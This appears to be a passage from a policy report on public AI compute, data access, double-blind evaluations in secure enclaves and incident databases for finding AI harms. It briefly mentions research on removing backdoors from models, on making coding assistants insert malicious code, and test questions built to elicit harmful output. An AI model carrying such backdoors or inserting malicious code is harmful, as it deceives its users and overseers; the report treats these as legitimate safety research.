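The bill would also add AI testbeds, which the pilot mostly lacks. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* reports that NAIRR's testbeds would be tied to a joint project with NIST. A testbed is a controlled setting for trying out a system before anyone relies on it, such as a simulated power grid for an AI that manages electricity. Researchers there could see failures caused by the surroundings as well as by the model, and the link with NIST would give them direct access to the people who write technical standards. The bill also covers "structured access" to AI models, meaning controlled use of a model without a copy of it, which might help with closed models if companies agreed to take part.

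The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50 lists no later action. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to send the House version, H.R. 2385, to the full House, after adding a requirement that NAIRR's different resources work together. At the same meeting, Representative Jay Obernolte withdrew an amendment to a separate AI security bill that would have raised the authorised funding of the federal testing centre to $100 million. The CREATE AI Act could still fail, as earlier attempts to pass it did despite support from both parties and from industry.

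### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain relies less on donations. The government pays for AIRR's machines, and British researchers, small businesses and start-ups can use them for free. The largest, Isambard-AI, cost £225 million. The University of Bristol built it with NVIDIA and the computer maker HPE, and now runs it. The other main site is Cambridge, which has a supercomputer called Dawn. In January 2026 the government put £36 million into increasing AIRR's capacity there sixfold by that spring, according to the UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026). The new chips come from NVIDIA's competitor AMD, making AIRR less dependent on one supplier.

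The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) commits up to £2 billion by 2030, including more than £1 billion for AIRR and up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. AIRR's capacity would rise from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second, and "AI" means that these are the fast, low-precision calculations that AI programs can use. Spending would grow over the period and exceed £300 million in 2029. The government also wants companies to help design, build and possibly operate some of the new machines, and it will rent cloud computing, so AIRR will become slightly more like NAIRR.

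The government has divided access into tracks. The general track is open to universities, public bodies and companies, and offers short projects with a simple application. Another track uses themed calls to support research on national priorities, such as nuclear fusion and medicine, and usually gives researchers more time. AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests public money in British start-ups, have their own tracks.

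The roadmap describes the policy as "Inclusivity, but not equality". Anyone can apply, but staff will favour large projects with credible plans and clear outcomes. Applicants who want to search for harms that nobody has described will find it hard to meet these criteria, because they cannot say what they will discover. They would probably do better on the general track, where the government promises to encourage new users and early-stage ideas.

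AISI avoids this competition. It decides how to divide its computing time between evaluations, attempts to break a model's safeguards and analysis of risks from the most advanced models. This helps with open-ended work, because its staff can follow up a strange result without writing a new application. The roadmap does not specify how many chips or hours AISI will get.

### Start-ups and testers on the same machine

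Isambard-AI has about 5,400 GPUs. A year has 8,760 hours, so if every chip worked all year, the machine would provide:

5,400 × 8,760 ≈ 47 million GPU hours

Repairs and gaps between jobs would reduce that. If the chips were busy 85% of the time, users would get about 40 million hours.

Start-ups alone have asked for more than that. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for a total of over 67 million GPU hours. Isambard-AI can supply at most 12 million GPU hours in three months, so it would need 17 months to meet these requests even if it served nobody else.

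The comparison makes the shortage look somewhat worse than it is, because not all the companies wanted to use their hours within three months, and people ask for more when something is free. The average request was for about 335,000 hours, and some applicants might have managed with half. But start-ups are only one group of users, and the government described Britain's older public systems as routinely oversubscribed.

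The unit can give each start-up it supports up to one million GPU hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. That is about 2% of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. The unit gave time to six start-ups in its first group, which would together use about 13% of the year's supply if each received the maximum. Their projects range from drug research to an AI coding assistant.

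A start-up's maximum award of one million hours would also cover the tests of all 780 pairs of abilities in the earlier example, with 220,000 hours to spare. It would cover only four sets of 30,000 runs of the eight-hour agent tests. AISI could use its share of AIRR for such testing only on models that it can run on public machines. When it tests a closed model through a company's own service, the company's chips do most of the computing.

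In June 2026 the government doubled the computing available to start-ups, but it did not state how many hours that meant. Other users may not have lost time, because the Cambridge upgrade was due that spring and would have enlarged the total. But the government's promises to start-ups and to AISI depend on the same limited pool of machines, and it has described the start-ups' gain more precisely than AISI's. If the government published a minimum number of hours for AISI, Parliament could check whether AISI still gets its share when demand rises.

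### Other countries

The European Union runs a network of AI Factories, which combine supercomputers with staff who help people use them. The EU and the host countries share the cost through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body that buys and runs supercomputers for Europe. Start-ups and small firms can use the machines free for research and innovation. EuroHPC had chosen 19 sites by October 2025, and British researchers can use some of them because Britain is a member of EuroHPC. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, nearly 19 times as many as Isambard-AI. Private investors would provide most of the capital, so businesses would probably have a stronger claim on the machines than outside safety researchers.

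The American Genesis Mission, which President Trump announced in November 2025, is a Department of Energy programme that aims to connect national laboratories, their data and new AI supercomputers. The department announced an initial $320 million for it that December. The laboratories are adding machines through partnerships with companies. NVIDIA and Oracle are working with Argonne National Laboratory on two systems, the larger of which is planned to have 100,000 chips. At Oak Ridge, AMD and its partners supply machines and capital, the laboratory supplies the site, and the two sides share the computing time. The mission could make far more public computing available than NAIRR does, but its purpose is to use AI for science, so a materials scientist has a much clearer claim to that computing than someone studying harm from chatbots.

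Canada set aside C$2 billion for computing in 2024. Up to C$1 billion goes to public supercomputers, up to C$700 million helps companies and universities build data centres, and up to C$300 million helps smaller firms buy computing time. The country's AI safety institute has a separate budget of C$50 million. Giving small firms money instead of hours on a particular machine lets them choose their supplier, but the state gets no lasting asset from that spending.

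India has taken that approach further. Private data centres own most of the chips in the IndiaAI Mission, and the government pays up to 40% of approved users' bills for them. In March 2024, the cabinet approved about 10,372 crore rupees (then roughly $1.25 billion) for the mission over five years. About 44% of that was for computing and 0.2% for the Safe and Trusted AI programme. The 0.2% reflects the priorities in the original budget, but it does not measure how much computing goes to risk research, because safety researchers can also apply for chips funded under the computing budget.

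South Korea gave up public control of its new national AI computing centre to attract companies. The government first wanted public investors to own 51% of the centre, but no company bid in two rounds in 2025. After it lowered the public stake to below 30%, a group led by Samsung SDS bid. The centre should have 15,000 advanced chips by 2028. A government with a minority stake will find it harder to reserve computing time for work that earns nothing, unless it writes that into the contract at the start.

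### How small the public share is

Public programmes own a small and probably falling share of the world's AI computing. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies owned about 80% of the computing performance of the AI supercomputers it tracked, up from 40% in 2019. Outside researchers can use only part of the other 20%, because it includes government machines that serve weapons laboratories, weather services and other official users.

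The British government accepts that public machines will make up only a small share of the country's capacity, and its figures allow a rough estimate of that share. If 5,400 chips provide most of AIRR's 21 exaFLOPS, expanding it to 420 exaFLOPS would take about 108,000 similar chips. Assuming that each needs about one kilowatt, including its share of the rest of the machine, they would draw about 108 megawatts. The government expects Britain to need at least 6,000 megawatts of data centres suitable for AI by 2030, so AIRR would have less than 2% of the total. Newer chips do more calculations for the same electricity, so using them would reduce AIRR's share of the power without making it less useful.

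Spending is just as uneven. Companies invested £44 billion in British AI data centres in the year before the roadmap, compared with up to £2 billion of public money over about five years. The largest cloud companies committed more than $300 billion worldwide in 2025, about 10,000 times NAIRR's $30 million for 2026.

The roadmap for this twentyfold expansion also contains a forecast that demand for computing at the frontier of AI will grow 10,000 times by the end of the decade. If that is right, public capacity in Britain will shrink 500-fold relative to what the leading developers want. The forecast may well be too high, but even at a tenth of that growth, AIRR would fall behind by a factor of 50.

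Whether this matters depends on the research. Researchers outside large companies could not use AIRR or NAIRR to train a rival to the strongest commercial models, so those who want to study how dangerous abilities emerge during such training will have to work with the developers or use smaller models. Testing a finished model takes much less computing. One thousandth of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity is about 47,000 GPU hours, enough for 47 of the 30,000-conversation tests described earlier. A public programme with a tiny share of the world's chips could therefore support a lot of risk research if it set aside a reasonable part of its computing time for that work.

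### How much goes to risk research

None of the NAIRR, AIRR, EU, Canadian, Indian or Korean programmes appears to publish the share of its computing that goes to research on harm from AI. NSF has sorted NAIRR's GPU hours by scientific field, but that doesn't show how many went to such research, because a project to make a chatbot faster and one to find out when it gives dangerous advice could both count as computer science.

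Two of the four projects that Antypas highlighted in April 2025 concerned flaws in AI systems. One was about removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and the other was the Utah study of compressed models. Officials pick examples that will interest their audience, so these four give only a hint of how much of NAIRR's computing goes to such work.

Any estimate would also depend on what counts as risk research. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes five projects. One is about crop pests and another is about planning cancer treatment. A third looks for ways to make AI coding assistants insert malicious code, which almost anyone would call risk research. A fourth builds a system for examining the inside of large language models, which could help find hidden dangers or simply help engineers build better models. The fifth tests how well AI can untie knots in a simulated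 rope. It found a limit to what the models could do, but it wasn't looking for harm. Depending on the definition, one, two or three of the five projects count as risk research.

Counting projects can also mislead, because one large training job may use more computing than a hundred small tests. Suppose 80 of NAIRR's 800 projects studied risk and used 500 GPU hours each, while the other 720 used 5,000 each. Risk research would make up 10% of the projects but only about 1% of the computing. That might be enough if those teams needed only 500 hours each, so a useful estimate would also have to include the requests that NAIRR turned down or cut.

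NAIRR already collects most of what such an estimate needs. Its rules require a public summary of every project, and its staff know how many computing hours each project received. If two people each spent five minutes on every summary, sorting 800 of them would take about 130 hours of work in total. NSF could then publish the totals with the definition they used. For AIRR, the government could start by publishing the number of computing hours on AISI's track.

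## Public data for finding AI harms

Even with plenty of computing time, a tester still needs data in which a harm would show up. Four kinds of data are useful, and different people hold them.

| Data | What an assessor can see in it | Who mostly holds it | What governments pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific and administrative datasets, such as health records | Whether an AI system's answers match known facts, and what changes after people start using it | Public bodies, hospitals and universities | Large programmes to store, connect and share the data |
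| Private test questions | How a model behaves on questions it did not meet in training | Testing bodies and non-profit groups | Staff at public testing bodies who write questions |
| Records of use | What people ask a system to do and how it responds | The companies that run the system and the organisations that use it | Tools for agencies to measure the AI they use themselves |
| Incident reports | Harm that somebody noticed and reported | Regulators, the OECD and a non-profit group | The OECD's collection and regulators' reporting systems |

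Test questions can detect only the harms their author thought to ask about, while the other kinds of data may contain evidence of harms nobody was looking for. In the earlier example of medical notes that leave out one symptom, a researcher with several years of health records might notice that the symptom stops appearing in them.

### What the large data programmes are for

In July 2026 NSF announced $83 million in awards through its Integrated Data Systems and Services programme. One award went to FabAID, a project led by the Morgridge Institute for Research in Wisconsin. FabAID will connect data stores with computers, including those in NAIRR, so that scientists can more easily find and prepare large datasets. NSF justifies the programme by its value for scientific discovery, the AI workforce and American competitiveness, and does not list assessing AI risks among the programme's purposes.

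In 2024, NSF created NAIRR Secure, the part of NAIRR for AI research that needs to protect privacy and security. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy lead it. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used it to develop models that write cancer reports without breaking health-privacy law, according to OpenMined's *One Year In*. Risk assessment is not a stated purpose of NAIRR Secure either, but the programme could help with it, because many harms in medicine would show up only in confidential records. OpenMined found that most of the proposals it received through NAIRR involved healthcare data. It is now working with Indiana University on software that removes identifying details from medical text. Outside assessors could use such software to read AI-drafted notes without learning who the patients were.

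Britain is building a National Data Library with more than £100 million of public money. The UK government's *National Data Library* (2026) lists the library's aims as better public services, economic growth, research, and AI development and use. The first five projects concern energy bills, support for people with long-term illnesses, social care, legal guidance for small businesses, and weather data. None is meant to assess AI, but the legal project might help testers do so. It will prepare authoritative texts for AI systems to read, and testers could check a chatbot's legal advice against them.

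The library held only non-personal, aggregated data when it opened in June 2026, as Global Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* (2026) reported. Aggregated data can hide harms that affect few people. If an AI system wrongly refuses benefits to 50 people with a rare disability, a national total of two million claims will barely change.

A separate British service, the Health Data Research Service, may be more useful. It will give researchers one secure place to apply for national health datasets, with up to £600 million from the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. The government expects it to start work by December 2026 and to be complete in December 2030. The service could hold the records a researcher would need to notice the missing symptom. But to connect the loss to an AI system, the researcher would also have to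 know which clinics used the system and when they started. The government could ask clinics to record this from the beginning, which would cost much less than reconstructing it later.

### Why test questions have to stay secret

If a test question was in a model's training data, the model's answer shows little about how it would handle a new question. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of new questions, but 300 of the 1,000 questions in a test have leaked into its training data, so it answers all of those safely. Its failure rate on the test will be 14%. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models.

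Evaluators therefore keep some questions private. But if they send these questions to a closed model through the company's ordinary service, the company can see them. It may promise not to store them, but evaluators have to trust that it won't. The company could instead give evaluators the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains why companies rarely agree to this. The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and a thief could misuse the weights or pass them to a hostile state.

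Good tests are also scarce in medicine. NIH (2026) and its contractor MITRE recommended a shared laboratory to supply researchers with benchmarks and test methods, after pilot projects showed that scientists were each building their own. The main aim is to speed up the use of AI in health research, but good tests would also expose faults.

### Sending the code to the data

A researcher can study data without receiving a copy by sending a program to run where the owner keeps the data. *A Privacy-Preserving Framework Using Remote Data Science for Inter-Institutional Student Retention Prediction* (Fields, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a NAIRR project that tried this method to predict which students at Concordia University Wisconsin would leave after their first year. American law restricts sharing student records, and two of the three researchers who built models worked at other universities,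 Marquette and Georgetown.

Concordia kept the records of 720 students on a computer with no direct internet connection. It then created fake records with the same columns and plausible values, such as ages from 18 to 25, and put them on a cloud server that all the researchers could use. Each researcher wrote a program and tested it on the fake records. Concordia's reviewer read the program to make sure it was not malicious and its output would not expose any student. An administrator copied the approved program to the secure computer, ran it on the real records and returned summary figures. The researcher could then improve the program and submit it again.

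The three models scored almost equally well overall. OpenMined's *NAIRR Project on Privacy-Preserving Student Retention Research* treats this as confirmation that the method did not reduce quality. This evidence is weak because all three researchers developed their models on the fake records, so none of the models came from someone who had explored the real records freely. All three models also missed about six in ten of the students who left.

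That restriction on exploring matters more when the aim is to find unexpected harm. Someone who browses real records may notice something strange, but Concordia's fake records had no statistical relationship to the real ones, so browsing them could not reveal anything strange in the real data. A researcher can partly get around this by asking broad questions. For medical notes, the first program might count how often each symptom appeared in each month, and a second could look more closely at any that became rarer. Each new question needs another review, though, and the process can be slow at first. In this project, OpenMined first spoke to Fields in March 2024, and the team first ran a researcher's program on the private records in April 2025. Setting up the software took more than two months the first time and two hours at a later event.

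Both sides had to rely on trust. Concordia trusted its reviewer to catch privacy leaks, and in one case the reviewer noticed that a program's output could let someone infer facts about individual students. The researcher needed those detailed results, so the reviewer used differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much anyone can learn about a single person. A reviewer can still miss a leak that comes from combining two results that are harmless on their own. If 20 students have an average grade of 3.00, and the average without one of them is 3.05, anyone can work out that the missing student's grade is 2.05.

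The researchers trusted Concordia to run their programs on all the real records and return the true results, and they had no reason to doubt it. But an AI company under investigation would have a motive to remove the worst cases from its records first, so an outside assessor would need a way to confirm that the records were complete.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its closed models, in which Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the usual problem to a student seeing the exam paper in advance. One evaluator, the non-profit institute AVERI, used questions from MLCommons, which writes AI benchmarks. No model had processed these questions before,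 and they were designed to elicit hate speech and help with weapons, cyberattacks, violent crime and self-harm. The other evaluator, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The tests used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in roughly these steps:

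1. The developer prepares the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the questions and the code that handles the answers.
2. One side rents an enclave from a cloud company. This lets it switch the enclave off but gives it no other advantage.
3. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of all the software running on it. Each side compares this with the fingerprint it expects, and sends nothing secret unless they match.
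4. Both sides upload their code and secret material through encrypted connections.
5. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. Either may black out sensitive parts, provided that a checking program confirms that the hidden parts use only permitted operations, none of which can send data out.
6. The enclave runs the test, gives the result to whichever side the two have agreed on, and shuts down.

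The encryption slows the chips by less than 5%, so most of the burden is people's time. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an earlier trial, in 2024, with Anthropic and the British institute AISI. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset instead of real secrets, so neither side had much to lose if the protection failed.

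In the 2026 tests, the evaluators no longer had to rely on Google's promise to ignore their questions, but they still had to trust Google in other ways. An enclave protects its contents only if the cloud company and the chip maker do not work together to break in. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the fingerprint. Outsiders could not rebuild an identical copy of the enclave's operating system to check it. AVERI also could not inspect all the code that ran the model, because Google judged that replacing the proprietary parts would take too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. An evaluator would also want proof that the model in the enclave is the same one customers use. Renting the enclave from a different cloud company would reduce the dependence on Google, but evaluators would still have to trust the chip maker.

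AVERI's staff decrypted and read the model's answers, so they had a chance to notice something their questions were not designed to find. An evaluator who received only an average score would not have that chance.

Private donors provided much of the money for this work. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* credits Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, with supporting it from early prototypes to the final tests. Singapore's government contributed expert staff and private questions, which made the tests more varied, but the tool itself is not an example of what public money achieved.

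The American testing centre, then called CAISI, signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) explains that the two will use OpenMined's software, PySyft, to study how to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the questions must stay confidential. The results will inform voluntary standards. NIST says the research will support its work on AI security, but its examples of what to measure are productivity gains and workforce effects, and it does not list finding harms as an aim. The centre could use the method to find harms, but the agreement does not oblige any company to open its models or records.

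### Records of how people use AI

An assessor would probably learn the most about everyday harm from records of use, but companies hold nearly all of them. Governments have records of their own staff's use. In March 2026 the American centre agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, build tools to measure how well AI systems perform after agencies start using them (NIST, 2026). With those tools, an agency might find that a system makes more mistakes on real benefit claims than it did in tests, but the tools would not cover use outside government, such as teenagers using a chatbot at home.

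Outsiders could study company records the way the researchers studied Concordia's. OpenMined has already tried something similar with training data. In its *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, outside evaluators examined, without taking a copy, an unpublished dataset that the research group EleutherAI had used for a language model. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) also lists work with the Christchurch Call, an international coalition against extremist content online. If a chatbot company agreed, an assessor could send it a program to count, for example, how often users who mentioned a medicine later said they felt ill.

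### Proposals for a national incident database

An incident database collects cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The best-known public collections are those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit group that runs the AI Incident Database. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues observe in *Message Incoming* (2024) that both depend mainly on press reports, which probably cover only a small fraction of incidents. Journalists are more likely to write about a wrongful arrest than about a slightly wrong tax calculation, even if the tax error harms far more people.

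The Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for a national database, which NIST would run at a cost of $10 million to $25 million a year. Companies, employees, researchers and members of the public could report harms, as well as hazards that might plausibly lead to harm. Each report would say whether the event arose from normal use or deliberate misuse. NIST staff would follow up credible threats, look for patterns and share what they learned with other agencies. Robusto makes much the same case in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Robusto worked on both papers, so they amount to a single proposal backed by two organizations. In 2024, one bill in Congress would have set up a public database, and another would have required a report on how to create one. Neither became law before that Congress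 ended.

Both papers describe a voluntary system, but some reporting has since become compulsory. The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. Both requirements concern severe events, so the reports are unlikely to cover small harms that affect many people. Companies can also report only the incidents they know about.

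### Why reports cannot give a rate of harm

A regulator would like to know how often a system does harm. Reports alone cannot tell it, because the number of reports depends on three things: the rate of harm, the number of uses, and the share of harms that people report. If R is the number of reports, N the number of uses and s the share reported, then:

rate of harm = R / (s × N)

Suppose a database receives 40 reports in a year that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. Nobody outside the company knows whether people asked it one million medical questions or ten million. People might report half of the harmful cases or only 1% of them, since many people never connect their illness with the advice.

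| Medical questions | Share of harms reported | Actual harms | Rate per million questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 50% | 80 | 8 |
| 10 million | 1% | 4,000 | 400 |
| 1 million | 50% | 80 | 80 |
| 1 million | 1% | 4,000 | 4,000 |

The same 40 reports are consistent with both a rate of 8 per million and a rate 500 times higher. Trends are just as hard to interpret. If the database receives 80 reports the next year, the chatbot may have become more dangerous, twice as many people may have used it, or a newspaper story may have prompted more users to report. For the same reasons, a chatbot with 10 reports is not necessarily safer than one with 40.

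Records of use can supply the missing figures. Suppose the company discloses that users asked ten million questions, and an independent assessor checks a random sample of 20,000 and finds eight dangerous answers that led to harm. That suggests a rate of 400 per million, or about 4,000 harms in all, of which people reported 1%. With only eight cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 170 to 790 per million, but this range is far narrower than the reports alone allowed. The assessor would also have to find out what happened to the users, which often cannot be determined from the conversation.

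Reports are much better at showing that a kind of harm exists than at measuring how often it occurs. One well-documented case is enough to show that the harm exists, and testers can use it to decide what to look for. A database of reports can therefore help identify unexpected harms even if nobody can calculate rates from it.

### Privacy, trade secrets and fear of lawsuits

People may not want strangers to study their medical records or chatbot conversations. Ipsos' *National Data Library Report* (2026) found that people in focus groups about the library wanted to know who could see which data and for what purpose. Removing names, keeping the data in one place and adding noise all help to address this concern, but they also make rare harms harder to find. If a data owner adds random noise of about 10 to every count, a count of 4,000 is still useful, but a count of 3 is not. Fields and colleagues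 withheld results for very small groups, which is a sensible way to protect students but could also hide the first few victims of a new kind of harm. A trusted public body might need permission to see small counts that it could not publish.

Companies worry that a report could give away trade secrets. Croxton and colleagues reply that only government agencies would see sensitive details, and that the form would require as little information as possible. Companies that let others see an anonymous, edited version of their report would get fuller or earlier access to the database. These terms would probably bring in more reports, but a short form may leave out facts that an analyst needs, such as the number of uses.

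Fear of lawsuits is harder to overcome. Croxton and colleagues chose NIST partly because it does not enforce rules against companies, and they expect companies that report to earn goodwill from the agencies that do enforce rules. But they also suggest that NIST could share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, and they do not specify the steps that would limit retribution against companies that report. A company's lawyer would want to know those steps before allowing a report. Congress could bar anyone from using a voluntary report as evidence against the company that made it, while leaving victims free to prove their case from other sources.

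Employees might report harms that their company will not. Both proposals would let employees hide their identity from everyone except the database's staff, and would forbid employers to punish them for reporting.

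## Whether lack of computing limits independent safety research

Publicly funded computing helps people find AI harms only if researchers outside AI companies are short of computing and would use additional computing to look for them. Most of the evidence is indirect. Researchers have counted the chips that published papers mention and compared what universities and companies study, and a few projects on public machines have produced results about risk.

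### How far universities fell behind

Universities used to build many of the largest AI models. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable models in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. Among models in the top quarter of their time for computing used, university labs produced about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that by 2024 companies produced nearly 90% of all notable models, and Epoch AI identified none from a university.

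Besiroglu and colleagues argue that this "compute divide" weakens outside scrutiny because companies now make most of the expensive models and share less of their work, which leaves outsiders less to test. They have some evidence that companies share less. From 94 NeurIPS conference papers that presented new models, they estimated that a team of university researchers would release its code about 81% of the time and a team of company researchers about 49%. But they did not count how many tests outsiders ran or how many flaws they found, so they inferred the effect on scrutiny rather than measuring it.

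But their data also include a case that suggests researchers can study a model without the computing needed to train it. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and by 2021 about 3% of all NeurIPS papers (65) studied it or ran experiments on it. Training such a model was already too expensive for many university projects, but they could afford to study BERT because Google had let everyone download it.

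For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed university AI researchers over three weeks in April 2024. Most relied on chips their institutions owned, and very few rented computing in the cloud. Allen and Taufer cite survey figures from the same year showing that a typical researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and that 85% had no cloud budget. Khandelwal and colleagues found their respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in Slack groups, so researchers unhappy with their computing resources may have been more likely to answer.

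Four GPUs are enough for some safety research but far too few for the rest. If the model fits on one GPU, a researcher with four could finish the earlier test of 30,000 two-minute conversations in about ten and a half days, but the 30,000 eight-hour agent runs would take nearly seven years.

### Chips and citations

Several researchers have asked whether teams with more computing publish more influential work. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 34,828 papers that eight leading AI conferences accepted from 2022 to 2024. A keyword search found 5,889 papers on foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Hao and colleagues used a language model to extract hardware details from each paper and surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

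The accepted papers used a median of four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Much risk research adapts or runs existing models, and teams that did so used fewer chips than teams that trained models from scratch.

Papers that used more GPUs received only slightly more citations. The link was stronger when Hao and colleagues measured total computing speed, which accounts for newer chips being faster. They also compared accepted and rejected papers at ICLR, the only one of the eight conferences that publishes its rejections. Accepted papers used somewhat more computing on average, but the two groups looked very similar.

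All these figures rest on incomplete reporting. Only about 16.5% of the papers disclosed the number of GPUs used. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues compared the published number with what the first author told them. Of these first authors, 46% reported using more GPUs than the paper stated, and 15% reported using fewer. Some explained that they had not counted GPUs used for experiments left out of the final paper.

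Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. They estimated the computing power of the hardware described in 13,921 papers from three conferences on language technology. They then took 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave full details, ranked each by citations against others on the same topic from the same year, and adjusted for team size and the number of institutions. Ten times as much computing power was associated with ranking about 3.5 places higher out of 100. Adding computing power to their statistical model explained only another 0.4% of the variation in rank. On a second measure of citations, the difference was 1.3 places, which could easily be due to chance.

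The 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of the computing power each year, but only 27% to 32% of the citations. Chen and colleagues measured the hardware's power but not how long it ran, so they counted a team that used eight chips for an afternoon the same as one that used them for six months.

### Why these comparisons cannot settle the question

Neither comparison can show what a government wants to know, which is what would happen if the same researchers had more chips. Suppose that papers from famous labs get 30 citations each and other papers get 10, regardless of how many chips they used. If 40 of 50 papers from famous labs used a lot of chips, and 10 of 50 other papers did, the papers that used a lot of chips will average 26 citations and the rest 14, even though the chips made no difference. A popular paper can also lead to more chips, because it makes it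 easier for the team to win a grant and buy hardware.

Chen and colleagues tried to account for reputation. When they controlled for the authors' earlier citations and their institutions' standing in a sample of 2,077 papers, the estimated effect fell from 3.1 places to 2.7. Reputation, as far as they could measure it, therefore explains part of the link but not all of it. They do not claim that computing causes the rest.

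The comparisons could also make computing look less important than it is. A study of AI agents that a researcher gave up on because it would take seven years on four chips was never published, so it appears in neither dataset. Researchers also tend to pick questions that suit their machines, so hardware will seem to matter little among the projects they finish. Besiroglu and colleagues found that in fields where abstracts mentioned computing more often, teams of only university researchers wrote a smaller share of the papers, which hints at this kind of selection.

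Citations are also a poor measure of whether anyone found a harm. A paper on a popular training method may get thousands, while a report that one hospital's chatbot gives bad advice about a rare drug may get five.

A lottery would give a much better answer. If NAIRR had 200 equally good proposals on AI risk but only enough computing time for 100, it could choose at random and, two years later, compare what the chosen and rejected groups had found. The rejected applicants would be no worse off than under any other way of choosing.

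### What universities and companies study

If lack of computing were the main obstacle to independent safety research, university researchers should do well on questions that need little computing, such as how people behave after months of talking to a chatbot. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers from five AI companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI, 1,178 were on safety and reliability. Company researchers concentrated on testing models and on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend), while university researchers did most of the work on bias.

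Neither group did much research on what happens once people use the systems. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words related to medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and other high-risk subjects. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers matched. With credit for each paper divided among its authors' institutions, universities produced the equivalent of 16 papers on behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion, and companies produced 6. None of these papers covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

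The 4% and 6% figures probably overstate the amount of risk research, because the search covered every paper on generative AI. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were about safety or reliability. But a keyword search misses papers that describe the same problem in different words.

Strauss and colleagues put much of the blame on outsiders' lack of access to usage records. A study of whether teenagers become dependent on a chatbot needs long records of conversations and some way to learn what happened to the teenagers, but it needs hardly any GPUs, so more computing would help little. Academic fashion may also be part of the explanation, since a computer scientist can publish a new test of a model much faster than a two-year study of its users. Counts of papers cannot separate the effect of fashion from that of limited access.

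### Access to models, staff and money

A researcher with plenty of GPU time still cannot run a closed model. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), an NSF workshop report, notes that some researchers work on company computers through joint projects or student internships but cannot always publish the results. Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2025), in *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure*, add that companies have little incentive to give independent evaluators the access they need, because outsiders might become competitors. They wrote for the Computing Research Association, which was asking for more federal money for its field, so they are not neutral, but their point about incentives is hard to dispute.

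Chen and colleagues warn that a paper based on tests through a company's service may mention no hardware, even if it depended on a lot of the company's computing. Their comparison therefore cannot show how much a lack of credits limits teams that run such tests.

A shortage of staff may limit independent safety research more than a shortage of chips. According to Taufer and colleagues, the share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022. People who run AI safety organisations often complain more about a lack of experienced researchers, who are needed to supervise newcomers, than about a lack of money.

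The survey by Hao and colleagues allows a rough comparison of staff and computing costs. The median project had four contributors and took 123 days. If each contributor worked half-time and cost $8,000 a month, staff would cost about $65,000. Running four GPUs continuously for the same period would take about 11,800 GPU hours and cost about $24,000 at $2 an hour. On these assumptions, free computing would remove a little over a quarter of the combined cost. However, the sample covers foundation model research in general, and Hao and colleagues asked authors what they had used, not what had held them back. A government would learn much more from a survey asking safety researchers to choose between 10,000 GPU hours, another colleague and access to a closed model.

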